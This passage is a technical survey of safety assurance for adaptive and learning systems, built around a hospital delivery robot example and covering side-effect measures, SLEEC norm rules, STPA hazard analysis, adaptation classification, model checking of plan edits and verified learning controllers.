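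A deeper problem for a duty to the surroundings is that both measures concern what the agent can still do, not what other people can. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, explain why this can be sensible. If the designers will reveal the true objective later, the agent does best by balancing its present reward against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. This protects the designers' chance to correct a mistake, but it protects a patient only if harm to the patient also limits the agent. If patients on crutches stop using the corridor, the robot loses no options that it needs and may reach most places more easily.

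### Rules with deadlines and exceptions

A third approach starts from what people expect in particular situations. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, have a fixed form:

when [event] and [condition] then [response] within [time] unless [exception] then [other response]

The condition, the time limit and the exceptions are optional. The rule for when a firefighting drone should sound its alarm and when it should fly home follows this pattern. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the rules govern a system's responses to particular conditions, not its overall objectives. The hospital robot would still try to shorten its deliveries, but only in ways the rules allow.

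*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others can write such rules together. The group chooses a principle, finds something observable that can stand in for it, and matches this to something the system can detect. For a robot that helps a person at home, the person's assent stands in for the principle of autonomy, and the robot detects that assent by voice recognition.

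For the hospital robot, two rules might read:

- Rule A: when FireAlarm then StartMoving within 1 minute
- Rule B: when StoppedForPatient then not StartMoving within 2 minutes unless staffWaveOn

Rule A gets the robot out of the escape route. Rule B gives a patient on crutches time to pass, unless a member of staff waves the robot on. Each looks reasonable alone, but they can conflict. Suppose the robot stops for a patient at 12:00:00, no staff are present, and the fire alarm sounds at 12:00:30. Rule A requires the robot to start moving by 12:01:30, but Rule B forbids it to start before 12:02:00. This conflict occurs whenever the alarm sounds less than a minute after the robot stops. If the alarm sounds later, the robot can wait the full two minutes and still meet its deadline.

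Software can find such conflicts without anyone having to imagine the scenario. One set of tools translates the rules into tock-CSP, a formal language in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of a unit of time. A model checker, which explores every possible sequence of events in a model, then searches for a sequence after which no behaviour obeys both rules. With 30-second units, it would find StoppedForPatient, tock, FireAlarm. Another tool, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), translates the rules into logic and searches for conflicts, redundant rules, harms the rules fail to prevent, and useful behaviour they rule out.

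Calinescu and colleagues describe a similar conflict for the home-care robot. It had to call for emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but if the user had fallen and did not want help, another rule forbade such calls for several minutes. They suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The same repair works in the hospital. If Rule B made the robot wait only 40 seconds, it would always have at least 20 seconds left to start moving. The hospital could instead add a fire exception to Rule B. The software reveals the conflict, but people have to decide how to weigh the patient beside the robot against everyone who needs the escape route.

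A more serious fault in the care robot's rules was that the robot could not call for help without the user's assent, which an unconscious person cannot give. The repaired rule requires assent only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new way to check this, such as asking whether the person is all right and recognising a reply. Defining a harm precisely can therefore show that a system lacks the means to detect it.

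The tools can find these faults only if someone has specified what the system must still be able to do and which harms it must avoid. For example, if the hospital lists delivery to every ward as essential, the software can detect that a ban on passing anyone in the physiotherapy corridor would make some deliveries impossible.

Even the word "unless" needs care, because an exception can have its own exception. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* describes a care robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but opens them even then if the user is also highly distressed.

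Earlier formal versions treated "unless" as "or", which leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions, as this 2026 paper points out. "P or Q or R" is not equivalent to "(P or Q) and (P or R)", because if only Q is true, the first is true and the second is false. Two engineers could therefore encode the same English sentence differently and build robots that behave differently. The people who wrote the sentence may not notice, because those without technical training find the model checker's results difficult to interpret, according to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025).

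Even when a set of rules is consistent, the system's behaviour still has to comply with it. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the care robot finished its current task before responding to an emergency. An automatic check found that the robot could take five minutes to call for help after a fall, when the rule allowed four. An adaptation could introduce the same fault after release, for example if a robot learned to finish more tasks by interrupting them less often. Proving that a system will still follow a rule after such learning is a separate problem.

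### Who decides what counts as harm

All three approaches require somebody to make choices in advance, although the choices differ.

| Approach | What people must supply | What it tends to miss | Who decides what counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dont-disturb and restore | Conditions to protect and the effects of every action | Unlisted harms, and harms that arise from people's reactions | Whoever writes the constraints |
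| Side-effect measures | A description of the world, a baseline and a penalty strength | Losses to others that leave the agent's own options intact | The designer, through technical settings |
| SLEEC rules | Situations, responses, deadlines, exceptions and ways to detect them | Situations that trigger no rule | The people invited to write the rules |

The hospital corridor that patients gradually stop using is a hard case for every approach. The harm is spread across many patients, each of whom loses only some practice, and it builds up over weeks. No single action by the robot makes a protected condition false. The robot's own options do not shrink, and no event triggers Rule A or Rule B.

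A rule could cover this harm if somebody suspected it:

- Rule C: when WeeklyReview and patientsPractising < 80% of the number before the last speed increase then RestoreOldSpeed within 1 day

The hospital would need a count from before the increase and a way to keep counting, perhaps by asking the physiotherapists. The rule would sometimes restore the old speed unnecessarily, such as when the clinic closed for a holiday. Somebody would also have to find the hazard before anyone could write the rule.

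Contested harms are harder to define, because people may disagree about whether there is anything to prevent, as with the robot's chime. Autili and colleagues argue that such disagreements make it difficult to define when a system has met an ethical requirement. A test can still measure the chime's volume, but whoever sets the limit decides the disagreement. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders may fail to agree on the rules, and they consider cancelling the project a proper outcome when that happens. They also know of no settled way to tell when a set of rules is complete enough.

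A hospital would probably combine these methods. Don't-disturb constraints suit severe harms that everyone recognises, such as a blocked fire door, and SLEEC rules suit encounters where timing and exceptions matter. Side-effect measures are not yet reliable enough for deciding whether a change is acceptable, but in simulation they might reveal effects that nobody had listed. Patients have no say in the 80 per cent threshold under any of these methods unless the hospital asks them.

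## Which adaptations need a safety assessment, and how are their hazards found?

The model text requires an assessment of each kind of change that could alter a system's effects on its surroundings, so someone must identify those kinds. The maker of the hospital robot could miss dangerous changes if it studied only those that looked dangerous, but studying every possible change in equal depth would use most of its effort on harmless ones. Diemert and Weber propose that engineers classify every change a managing system can make and use the class to decide how much evidence the change needs.

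Their scheme is for safety-critical self-adaptive systems, whose managed system could contribute to an accident if it misbehaved. Only the managed system's functions count in this test because that part acts on the world, although the managing system can cause harm by giving it bad settings. An adaptation is safe if none of the settings it can produce leads to a hazardous state and switching between settings is also safe. For example, the robot's adaptation could be unsafe if it reloaded its brake settings while moving, even if the old and new settings were both safe.

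### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber use the example of a water heater whose controller compares the water's temperature with a target and adjusts the heating element. When the target is raised, the managing system retunes the controller's gains so that the water reaches it within 60 seconds. The hazard is that water leaves the heater at more than 90 °C for longer than two seconds.

The four types differ in how an adaptation affects safety-critical functions and the assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

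| Type | Which adaptations | What the maker must show before release | What the system must show in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: non-interference | Those that do not affect safety-critical functions | The adaptation cannot interfere with those functions | Nothing further |
| I: static assurance | Those with options that the maker has defined and found safe in all permitted conditions | Every option is safe, the system uses no others, and switching is safe | Nothing further |
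| II: constrained assurance | Those with options that the maker has defined but that are safe only in certain conditions | Every option is safe in its stated conditions, the system uses no others, and switching is safe | The conditions hold now, and the system can cope if they cease to hold or this is unlikely enough |
| III: dynamic assurance | Those with options that the maker cannot define in advance | The adaptation is reasonably safe on the evidence available, the system has a suitable way to judge new options and rejects those that fail, and switching is safe | The chosen option passed its checks, and warning signs remain acceptable |

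The heater's retuning is Type 0 if a separate monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds of the water passing 90 °C. The maker then has to show that the monitor is reliable and that retuning cannot affect it. Without a monitor, retuning is Type I if the heater chooses among ten sets of gains that analysis and simulation have shown do not overheat the water. A continuous range of gains would also qualify if the maker had shown the whole range to be safe.

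In the Type II version, one of the ten sets heats aggressively and is safe only when the incoming water is fast-flowing and colder than 2 °C. The heater starts with cautious gains and switches to the aggressive set only after measurements over a long period confirm those conditions. It also records the new restriction in its assurance case. In the Type III version, a neural network replaces the controller, and the managing system rewrites it. Nobody could test every possible network in advance, so the heater runs each candidate through simulations before using it. Afterwards, it resets the controller if the water spends too long within 5 per cent of the limit.

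The type of an adaptation depends on what the program can change, not on whether it learns. A learning program that chooses among ten safe sets of gains may choose badly and heat the water slowly, but it cannot overheat it, whereas one that invents new gains could. This makes the type a better dividing line than whether a model is locked.

Diemert and Weber have tried the scheme only on examples, and they acknowledge it may omit some types or require too much or too little evidence. They would probably fit a separate monitor to a real heater, since the other types matter mainly where no independent monitor is feasible.

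### Three changes to the delivery robot

Suppose that the hospital robot can learn local accents, retune its top speed and retrain its obstacle detector.

Learning accents is Type 0 if the robot uses speech only to take delivery orders and processes it on a computer with no connection to the motors. If staff can also stop the robot by shouting "stop", learning accents affects a safety-critical function and needs a higher class.

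Retuning the top speed is Type I if the maker and the hospital have shown that every speed up to 1.1 metres per second is safe wherever the robot may go. If they also allow 1.3 metres per second, but only while the physiotherapy clinic is closed, the retuning becomes Type II. The robot then needs evidence that the clinic is closed before it goes faster than 1.1 metres per second.

Retraining the detector on the robot's own camera images is Type III, because nobody can list the detectors that might result. The robot would have to test each new detector before using it, including on people with crutches, and monitor it for problems afterwards.

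The scheme covers changes that the managing system makes, so it excludes an overnight update from the supplier. In a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend an impact assessment for such updates too, because a new version of one component may require new protections elsewhere. Legal thresholds for reassessment need not match any of the four types.

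### Finding hazards by studying control

A classification is unreliable if the list of hazards behind it is incomplete. Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, also looks for dangerous interactions between parts that work correctly. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so although no part had failed, the rental cars disabled themselves and blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

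Engineers now use the method on hospital equipment. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), for example, describes its use on a robot that assists with breast X-rays. For the delivery robot, the four steps might go as follows.

1. Define losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people concerned value and consider unacceptable to lose. Here it is L-1, a person in the corridor suffers an injury. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as H-1, the robot is too close to a person to stop in time. Brake failure would be a cause of this hazard and belongs in step 4. Reversing the hazard gives a first constraint: the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person.
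2. Draw the control structure. This diagram shows who or what controls each part, and what information comes back. The drive controller commands the motors and brakes and receives data from the obstacle detector. The managing system sets the drive controller's speed limit and receives trip times. The hospital sets the range for the managing system and receives reports. The diagram would reveal that the managing system receives nothing from the physiotherapists.
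3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which this can happen, which the table below applies to the speed limit.
4. Find loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe command might have no effect.

| Problem with the command | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The managing system does not lower the limit when the floor is wet |
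| The controller gives it in the wrong context | The managing system raises the limit while patients are practising |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The managing system lowers the limit after the robot has entered the clinic's corridor |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The managing system keeps the higher limit in force after the clinic opens |

Analysts must list these actions even if the obstacle detector should prevent an injury, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. The last action could occur if the clinic added an early session and nobody updated the timetable stored in the robot. The safety constraint might then be: "The managing system must restore the limit of 1.1 metres per second before the clinic opens, and must keep to that limit whenever it cannot confirm that the clinic is closed." A sensor on the clinic door would give better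 confirmation than a timetable.

Losses can include harms other than injuries. For example, the hospital could list "patients lose a place to practise walking" as a loss, and the analysts would then have to identify what information would reveal it.

### When the controlled system can itself change

Earlier hazard analyses of self-adaptive systems generally looked for failures in the managed system and assumed that the managing system carried out its changes correctly. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) also covers the managing system. It provides a general control structure in which the monitoring, analysing, planning and executing steps are each a controller. Analysts add the system's details, classify its adaptations, and then use a checklist for each type of adaptation.

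Even Type 0 has a checklist, because software that collects data for the managing system might take processor time from a critical task. For Type I, analysts consider whether a fault could introduce a setting outside the approved list or corrupt the list itself. For Type II, they also consider whether information about the conditions that make a setting safe could be late or wrong. For Type III, they also consider whether goals could conflict and whether a fallback could start too late or not at all. The 2023 version also relaxes Type II. Under the original scheme, each change could only add restrictions, so the heater could not have returned to its cautious gains in spring.

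Diemert and Weber applied the method to their heater, to the wireless sensor network DeltaIoT, which reports incidents to security staff, and to the unmanned underwater vehicle UNDERSEA.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| DeltaIoT | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| UNDERSEA | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

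In one DeltaIoT scenario, interference stops some sensors from transmitting. The managing system looks for a better network configuration but finds none that satisfies all its conflicting goals, so it changes nothing. An incident then occurs, and the security staff never hear of it. An analysis limited to broken parts could easily miss this hazard, because the planner's only failure is not finding a plan.

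The counts show that the method can produce plausible hazards for different kinds of system, but not how many hazards it missed. Diemert and Weber usually recorded only one or two scenarios for each unsafe action. They did not compare the method with ordinary STPA or test whether other analysts would reach the same results. The method applies only before release and only to systems built around the four-step loop. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found everything older methods found, and more, in every comparison, but they are promoting their own method. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) has since proposed a more formal procedure for writing scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps.

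### A hazard that needs two adapting robots

The hospital's second robot, from another supplier, creates hazards that neither robot has alone. Suppose each may raise its speed limit from 1.1 to 1.3 metres per second at night. Both slow down by 0.5 metres per second every second, so each one's braking distance in metres is the square of its speed (v² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = v²). At one corner, they first detect each other 3 metres apart, and both brake immediately.

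| Speed limits (metres per second) | Combined braking distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 + 1.21 = 2.42 metres | Both stop in time |
| 1.3 and 1.1 | 1.69 + 1.21 = 2.90 metres | Both stop in time |
| 1.3 and 1.3 | 1.69 + 1.69 = 3.38 metres | They collide |

Each supplier could test its faster robot against the other one as installed and find nothing wrong. The analysis would run from loss to constraint like this:

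- Loss: a collision injures a porter walking beside one of the robots.
- Hazard: the robots approach each other with too little room for both to stop.
- Unsafe control action: one managing system raises its limit to 1.3 while the other robot's limit is already 1.3.
- Loss scenario: the managing system still stores the speed limit that the other robot had at installation.
- Safety constraint: the robots' combined braking distance must always be shorter than the distance at which they first detect each other.

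Sharing the current limits would not be enough, because if both managing systems checked at the same moment, each would find the other robot at 1.1 and both would speed up. The constraint therefore needs a second sentence: "Only one robot may change its limit at a time, and a robot that does not know the other's limit must assume 1.3." Neither supplier controls both robots, so the hospital has to enforce this.

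Ordinary STPA can find such a hazard if the analyst puts both robots in one control structure. Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, makes the search systematic by examining combinations of commands from several controllers for gaps, overlaps and mismatches in authority. In a case study of piloted and unpiloted aircraft working together, the method found causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed.

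### Changes that nobody foresaw

A weakness of classifying changes before release is that someone has to foresee which ones can affect safety. The managers of the X-15 programme did not think the wingtip probe was critical to flight. The screen that forecasts the hospital robot's waiting time would probably count as Type 0 because it is not connected to the brakes, but it could double the wait for urgent medicines.

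The right class can also change while the software stays the same. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems, one of which warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. The warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls their decisions. Rismani and colleagues also repeatedly found scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards, so they want analysts to repeat the analysis as the system and its use change. Because the results depend on the analyst's assumptions, they suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their findings, which takes time and expertise.

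To address the problem of foresight, the system can block any change that is not on the approved list, or send it to a person. For changes too frequent to document one by one, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest setting permitted ranges for the parameters and monitoring performance continually. Blocking unlisted changes or sending them to a person is a good default for settings, because a gap in the list then doesn't let an untested change through automatically. It does not prevent a change that somebody has wrongly listed as harmless, or emergent behaviour, which may involve no change of settings.

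Blocking also has drawbacks. Diemert and Weber note that restricting where a system may operate can severely limit its usefulness, and a refusal can be dangerous. If the robot's brakes wore out faster than expected, it might need to go slower than its approved minimum speed, and a strict block would prevent it from slowing down enough. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that blocking an update can also leave a critical flaw in place. The block therefore needs a safe fallback, and stopping is not always safe.

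If each of 20 robots referred ten changes a week to a person, and each review took 15 minutes, the hospital would need 50 hours of expert time a week. That time should fall if the maker treats each referral as a gap in its classification, analyses that kind of change once, and adds it to the list with suitable limits.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a limited release first when a change's effects are hard to predict. The hospital might try a new detector on one robot before installing it on the rest. The hospital would then be running two versions of the robot, and would need to check how they behave when they meet.

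## When can it be proved that an adaptation preserves safety?

Proving that an adaptation, such as a new detector on a robot, preserves safety requires a precise safety property and a mathematical model of the system. The proof covers every sequence of events that the model allows, including those too rare to appear in any trial, but it applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate.

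The standard technique for software is model checking. Engineers describe the system as a finite set of states and the steps between them, and write the property they want to prove in a logical notation. A program called a model checker then follows every possible step from the initial states until it has visited every state the system can reach. If it finds no violation, the property is true of the model.

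If the model checker finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to the violation, which engineers can use to find the fault. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) cites a system for making buildings more resistant to earthquakes, in which model checking exposed an error that would have worsened the vibrations. Model checking can also test whether a required event eventually happens. A finite plan that runs for ever has to repeat itself somewhere, so the model checker looks for a loop in which the event never occurs.

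### Edits that preserve a property

Weld and Etzioni called for programs that avoid harming people. In response, Diana Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, wanted agents that could learn in use and still obey fixed limits. An agent can recheck its plan after every change, but a full recheck may take too long when it has to act quickly, so she looked for kinds of change that don't need one.

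Her example is a planetary mission with a lander and two rovers. The far rover collects samples and passes them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to the lander. Each vehicle's plan is a finite-state automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, with a condition for following each arrow. The far rover is collecting or delivering, the intermediary is receiving or delivering, and the lander is transmitting to Earth, pausing or receiving. Because the vehicles act at the same time, the model checker examines a joint plan with 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations of states.

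Gordon studied two classes of property. An invariance property requires that something never happens, such as the intermediary delivering while the lander transmits. A response property requires that a trigger is always followed by a response. For example, after the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. The original plans satisfied both properties. Only the invariance property is a safety property in the strict sense, but a missing response can also do harm, as when a medicine never reaches its ward.

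The vehicles adapt by making small edits to their plans. For instance, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the action of transmitting. The table gives Gordon's results for edits to a single plan that satisfied the property before the edit.

| Edit | Invariance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an arrow or an action, or narrow a condition | Always preserved | Always preserved |
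| Move a condition to another existing arrow from the same state, or to a loop back to that state | Always preserved | May break |
| Add an arrow or an action, widen a condition, or move a condition to a new arrow that leads to another state | May break | May break |

A removal preserves every property that the original plan satisfies. Let L(S) be the set of all action sequences that plan S allows. The plan satisfies a property if every sequence in L(S) does. A removal produces a plan S′ that allows no new sequences, so L(S′) ⊆ L(S), and every remaining sequence already satisfies the property. This is true even if the deleted arrow lay between a trigger and its response, because the sequences that used the arrow disappear completely.

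That argument implies that a plan with no sequences left satisfies every property, even though such a plan is useless. Gordon leaves it to the learning program to avoid edits that produce useless plans.

### A small plan for the delivery robot

Suppose that the hospital robot follows this plan, in which it takes the lift route if it finds someone in the corridor.

| State | Step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
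| Dock | Load | Corridor |
| Corridor | Drive slowly (nobody ahead) | Ward |
| Corridor | Drive fast (nobody ahead) | Ward |
| Corridor | Stop (somebody ahead) | Lift |
| Lift | Ride | Ward |
| Ward | Unload | Dock |

The hospital wants an invariance property, that the robot never squeezes past a person, and a response property, that every load is eventually followed by an unload. The plan satisfies both because no step allows squeezing past a person and every route from the dock reaches the ward within three steps.

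| Edit | Never squeezes past | Every load is unloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Remove fast driving | Preserved | Preserved |
| Remove slow driving | Preserved | Preserved |
| After stopping, stay in the corridor and look again | Preserved | Broken by load, stop, stop, stop and so on |
| Allow squeezing past, as a new step from corridor to ward | Broken by load, squeeze past | Preserved |

The adaptation that keeps the robot in the corridor takes the "stop" condition off the arrow leading to the lift and puts it on a loop. This makes no new action possible, so it cannot break an invariance property, but it does let the robot repeat one action for ever. Squeezing past is a new action that the robot can reach from its dock, and it is the forbidden one.

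The maker could therefore assess removals once, before release, and let the robot make them without checking these properties again. But removals are not always cautious. If the robot can no longer drive slowly, it drives fast whenever the corridor is clear. Neither property forbids this, so the guarantee, which covers only the written properties, does not rule it out.

The results also change when several agents have separate plans. Removals still preserve every property, but moving a condition can now break an invariance property. Suppose the lander edits its plan to keep transmitting in a situation where it used to switch to receiving. This loop is harmless for the lander alone, but in the joint plan it allows the intermediary to reach its delivering state while the lander is still transmitting, and the next step may be the forbidden combination. The hospital's two robots have the same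 problem, because a proof about one robot's plan may no longer hold after an edit when the model includes the other robot.

### Rechecking only what has changed

For edits without a guarantee, Gordon developed faster checks that rely on the plan having passed verification before the edit. One starts from the states the edit affected, follows only the altered action at first, and then searches onward. Another applies when an agent widens a condition in a single plan. For an invariance property, this check only has to test whether the newly permitted actions include the forbidden one, because the edit adds no other reachable actions.

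She tested the checks on random plans for three agents, with up to 45 states each. At the maximum size, the joint plan has 45³ = 91,125 states, and with 12 possible joint actions its table has about 1.1 million entries. The times below are averages over 30 runs on a workstation of the period and include rebuilding the joint plan where necessary.

| Edit | Property | Full recheck (seconds) | Incremental recheck (seconds) |
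|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to one agent's plan | Invariance | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Any change to one agent's plan | Response | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Widened condition in a joint plan | Invariance | 0.21 | 0.000002 |
| Widened condition in a joint plan | Response | 2,871 | 0.000006 |

Gordon's headline speed-up of about half a billion times comes from the last row, but the comparison overstates the quick test's advantage. The widened conditions caused an average of 12,553 violations, and the full recheck began another search for each one. It would probably have finished much sooner if it had stopped at the first. The quick test also rejects some safe edits, and at this size half of its results were false alarms. However, it never accepts an unsafe edit, so its mistakes may make the agent miss an improvement but don't endanger anyone. The agent can try many other edits in the time one full recheck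 takes.

The more modest figures in the first two rows, which come from random plans, are a better guide to what incremental checking gains in general. Gordon's method does not cover deadlines or probabilities, so it could not check a rule that the robot must start moving within a minute of a fire alarm, or that it must reach the ward in 99 trips out of 100.

### Properties that hold across the change

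Gordon's results compare a plan before and after an edit, but a system may also do harm at the moment it switches. Suppose the hospital requires that the robot's speed never rises by more than 0.1 metres per second from one step to the next. The robot cruises at 1.0 metre per second under its old program and at 1.3 under its new one. Each program satisfies the requirement by itself because it accelerates the robot gently from rest, but switching from the old program to the new one in the middle of the corridor could make the speed jump by 0.3.

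Engineers often write such properties in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Zhang and Cheng (2006), in *Using temporal logic to specify adaptive program semantics*, extended it for programs that adapt. Their extension, A-LTL, has an "adapt" operator, which one can write as

φ –Ω→ ψ

The program satisfies φ up to some state and ψ from the next state onwards, and the pair of states on either side of the switch satisfies Ω. For the robot, φ and ψ describe the old and new programs, and Ω could require the speeds just before and after the switch to differ by no more than 0.1. Zhang (2007) proves in *A Formal Approach to Providing Assurance to Dynamically Adaptive Software* that ordinary linear temporal logic can express everything A-LTL can. The advantage of A-LTL is that engineers can describe the old program, the new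 program and the switch separately.

Zhang distinguishes three ways to switch:

- One-point adaptation: the old program continues until it has met all its obligations, and then the new one takes over. This works only if the old program is sure to reach such a point.
- Guided adaptation: after a request to change, the system restricts the old program so that it reaches such a point.
- Overlap adaptation: the new program starts before the old one finishes, under restrictions that keep them from interfering. This suits services that cannot pause.

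Under all three, if a condition concerns a single state and never holds in either program, it never holds in the whole run. In a one-point switch, for instance, every state belongs to the old part or the new part, and neither part contains a violation. Zhang proves a similar result for simple response properties. The results do not extend to every temporal property. They do not cover the robot's limit on acceleration, for example, because it compares two states.

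Whether a component can be swapped safely also depends on what it is doing at the time. Zhang defines a swap as safe if every working component still has the components it depends on and the swap does not interrupt an exchange that has to finish. For example, if the receiver of an encrypted audio stream replaces its decoder while packets encoded for the old one are still on their way, it cannot read those packets, so both ends have to wait until they have arrived.

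Zhang demonstrated the point with a Java program that passes data between its parts and can change how it does so while running. The design delays the switch until the old buffer is empty. When he partly removed that check, some runs completed the switch before all the data had arrived.

The hospital robot loads new settings only at its charging dock, which serves as its safe state. One-point adaptation is enough if the robot always returns to the dock. If a steady stream of orders could keep it from returning, guided adaptation would make it refuse new orders once a change was waiting.

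### When the right model is unknown

A controller that has been proved safe can still cause an accident if its model of the physical world is wrong. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with a set of candidate models rather than one. Each consists of equations for how the world behaves, a control program, a safety property, and a proof that the program maintains the property if the equations are right.

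Engineers expand the set of models with verification-preserving model updates, which take a model and its proof and produce a new model with a new proof. One update adds an error term for imperfect sensors or motors, widens the controller's margins to match, and revises the proof. Another replaces a stationary obstacle in the model with one that moves in a circle. Engineers normally apply these updates at design time because recomputing models and proofs is slow.

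While the system runs, its learning program may choose only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate model. After each action, it discards any candidate whose predictions conflict with the result. As the set shrinks, the program has more actions to choose from. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system always remains safe if one of the original candidates is accurate and some action is always safe under all the remaining candidates. The program never discards an accurate candidate, because that candidate's predictions never conflict with what happens, so every action the program takes must be safe under it.

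Suppose the hospital robot must be able to stop within 1.5 metres, and its maker has three candidate values for how quickly it can brake.

| Candidate | Deceleration (metres per second squared) | Highest safe speed (metres per second) | Predicted stop from 0.6 metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, good brakes | 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.36 metres |
| Worn brakes | 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.45 metres |
| Wet floor | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.60 metres |

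At first the robot has to stay below 0.95 metres per second, which is safe under all three candidates. It then brakes gently from 0.6 metres per second and stops in 0.36 metres. This rules out the second and third candidates, so the robot may travel at 1.22 metres per second.

This is safe only if the floor stays dry. If the robot drives onto a wet patch at 1.22 metres per second, it needs 2.5 metres to stop. The theorem assumes that one candidate is accurate throughout, and here none is. For tasks with separate stages, Fulton and Platzer restore all the candidates at the start of each stage. The robot could do the same whenever it enters a new corridor, but the guarantee would still fail if there were a spill within the corridor, unless one of the candidates allowed for sudden changes in grip.

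The researchers tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car, with an unknown factor distorting its acceleration. The method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method using a single model had 204. The factor stayed the same within each episode. The simulation also used simplified equations and safety checks that the researchers had translated by hand, so the proofs did not cover the exact code that ran.

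### Controllers that a language model writes

Language models can now write controllers, and these don't have to be taken on trust if a model checker examines them before use. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to systems that move between related environments, such as a robot working in buildings with different maps. The controller is an ordered list of rules about which actions the system may take. Before each run, the managing system checks its current rule list against a model of the new environment. If the list fails, the managing system tries others from a library, and if they all fail, a language model writes a new one.

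The model checker calculates the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement. When a list fails, the language model receives the results, the states where runs most often go wrong, and the rule responsible. In one case, a rule allowed a move that might slip into a moving obstacle, and the language model added a condition to exclude such moves. If it cannot produce a list that passes, the system postpones the run by default.

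In the main test, a simulated agent had to visit three places on a grid in a set order while avoiding an obstacle. The language models' lists passed for about 90 per cent of maps that the models had not seen, compared with at most 77 per cent for controllers from other learning methods. Across the tests, checking a stored list was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new controller for one map.

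However, a pass shows only that the controller meets the chosen threshold. On the grid, the agent had to avoid the obstacle with a probability of at least 0.7 on the way to each goal, so a controller could pass and still collide on up to 30 per cent of trips to each goal. Arya and colleagues set that threshold for a research problem. A hospital would need a far stricter one, as well as good evidence for the probabilities in the model, such as how often the robot's wheels slip.

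*Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) uses "verification" to mean testing rather than proof. Its method also limits an agent's controller to a finite set of rules, and it maps each kind of failure to a permitted edit, which may add a rule, delete one or change its priority. It then tests the repaired controller in simulations not used in the repair. In a simplified stock-control problem, one edit repaired erratic ordering after a smoothing rule was removed. No single edit could repair failures caused by a lack of resources, and the method rejected partial repairs that broke other limits. This is a disciplined way to test changes and trace their effects, but a controller that passes a sample of simulations could still fail in others.

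All these methods need a description of the controller in states, rules or equations. Retraining the hospital robot's obstacle detector would change many weights at once and would match none of Gordon's edits. It is also hard to define "a person on crutches" in terms of camera pixels, so there may be no precise property to check. The maker can still prove properties of the software around the detector. For example, if separate code limits the robot's speed whatever the detector reports, a proof that the robot never exceeds 1.1 metres per second remains valid after any retraining that doesn't change that code.

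### Limits of proof

Model checking becomes harder as the number of interacting parts grows, because each part multiplies the number of joint states. Three of Gordon's larger plans produce 91,125 joint states, four produce about 4.1 million, and ten produce about 34 quadrillion. Methods for compressing the search had handled a system with 10¹²⁰ states by 1994, but Gordon notes that many have restricted uses and few are completely automatic. Zhang proposes checking each program and each switch separately, which divides the work of verification by the number of programs the system can switch between.

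Finding a good adaptation can be harder still. In *Viable Algorithmic Options for Creating and Adapting Emergent Software Systems*, Wareham and de Haan (2022) study systems that assemble themselves from a library of components, like Porter and Rodrigues Filho's web server. They show that, with no restrictions on the software, no algorithm can always find a combination that meets the requirements and scores best on a measure such as size. This is for the same kind of reason that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

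The problem remains intractable even if every candidate system runs quickly. If some widely believed conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, are true, no efficient algorithm can solve it in general, even approximately. Many restrictions on the number or size of the components don't make it tractable, although some combinations of restrictions do. Wareham and de Haan warn against concluding that such software is impossible. An exhaustive search was enough for the web server because it had only 42 configurations.

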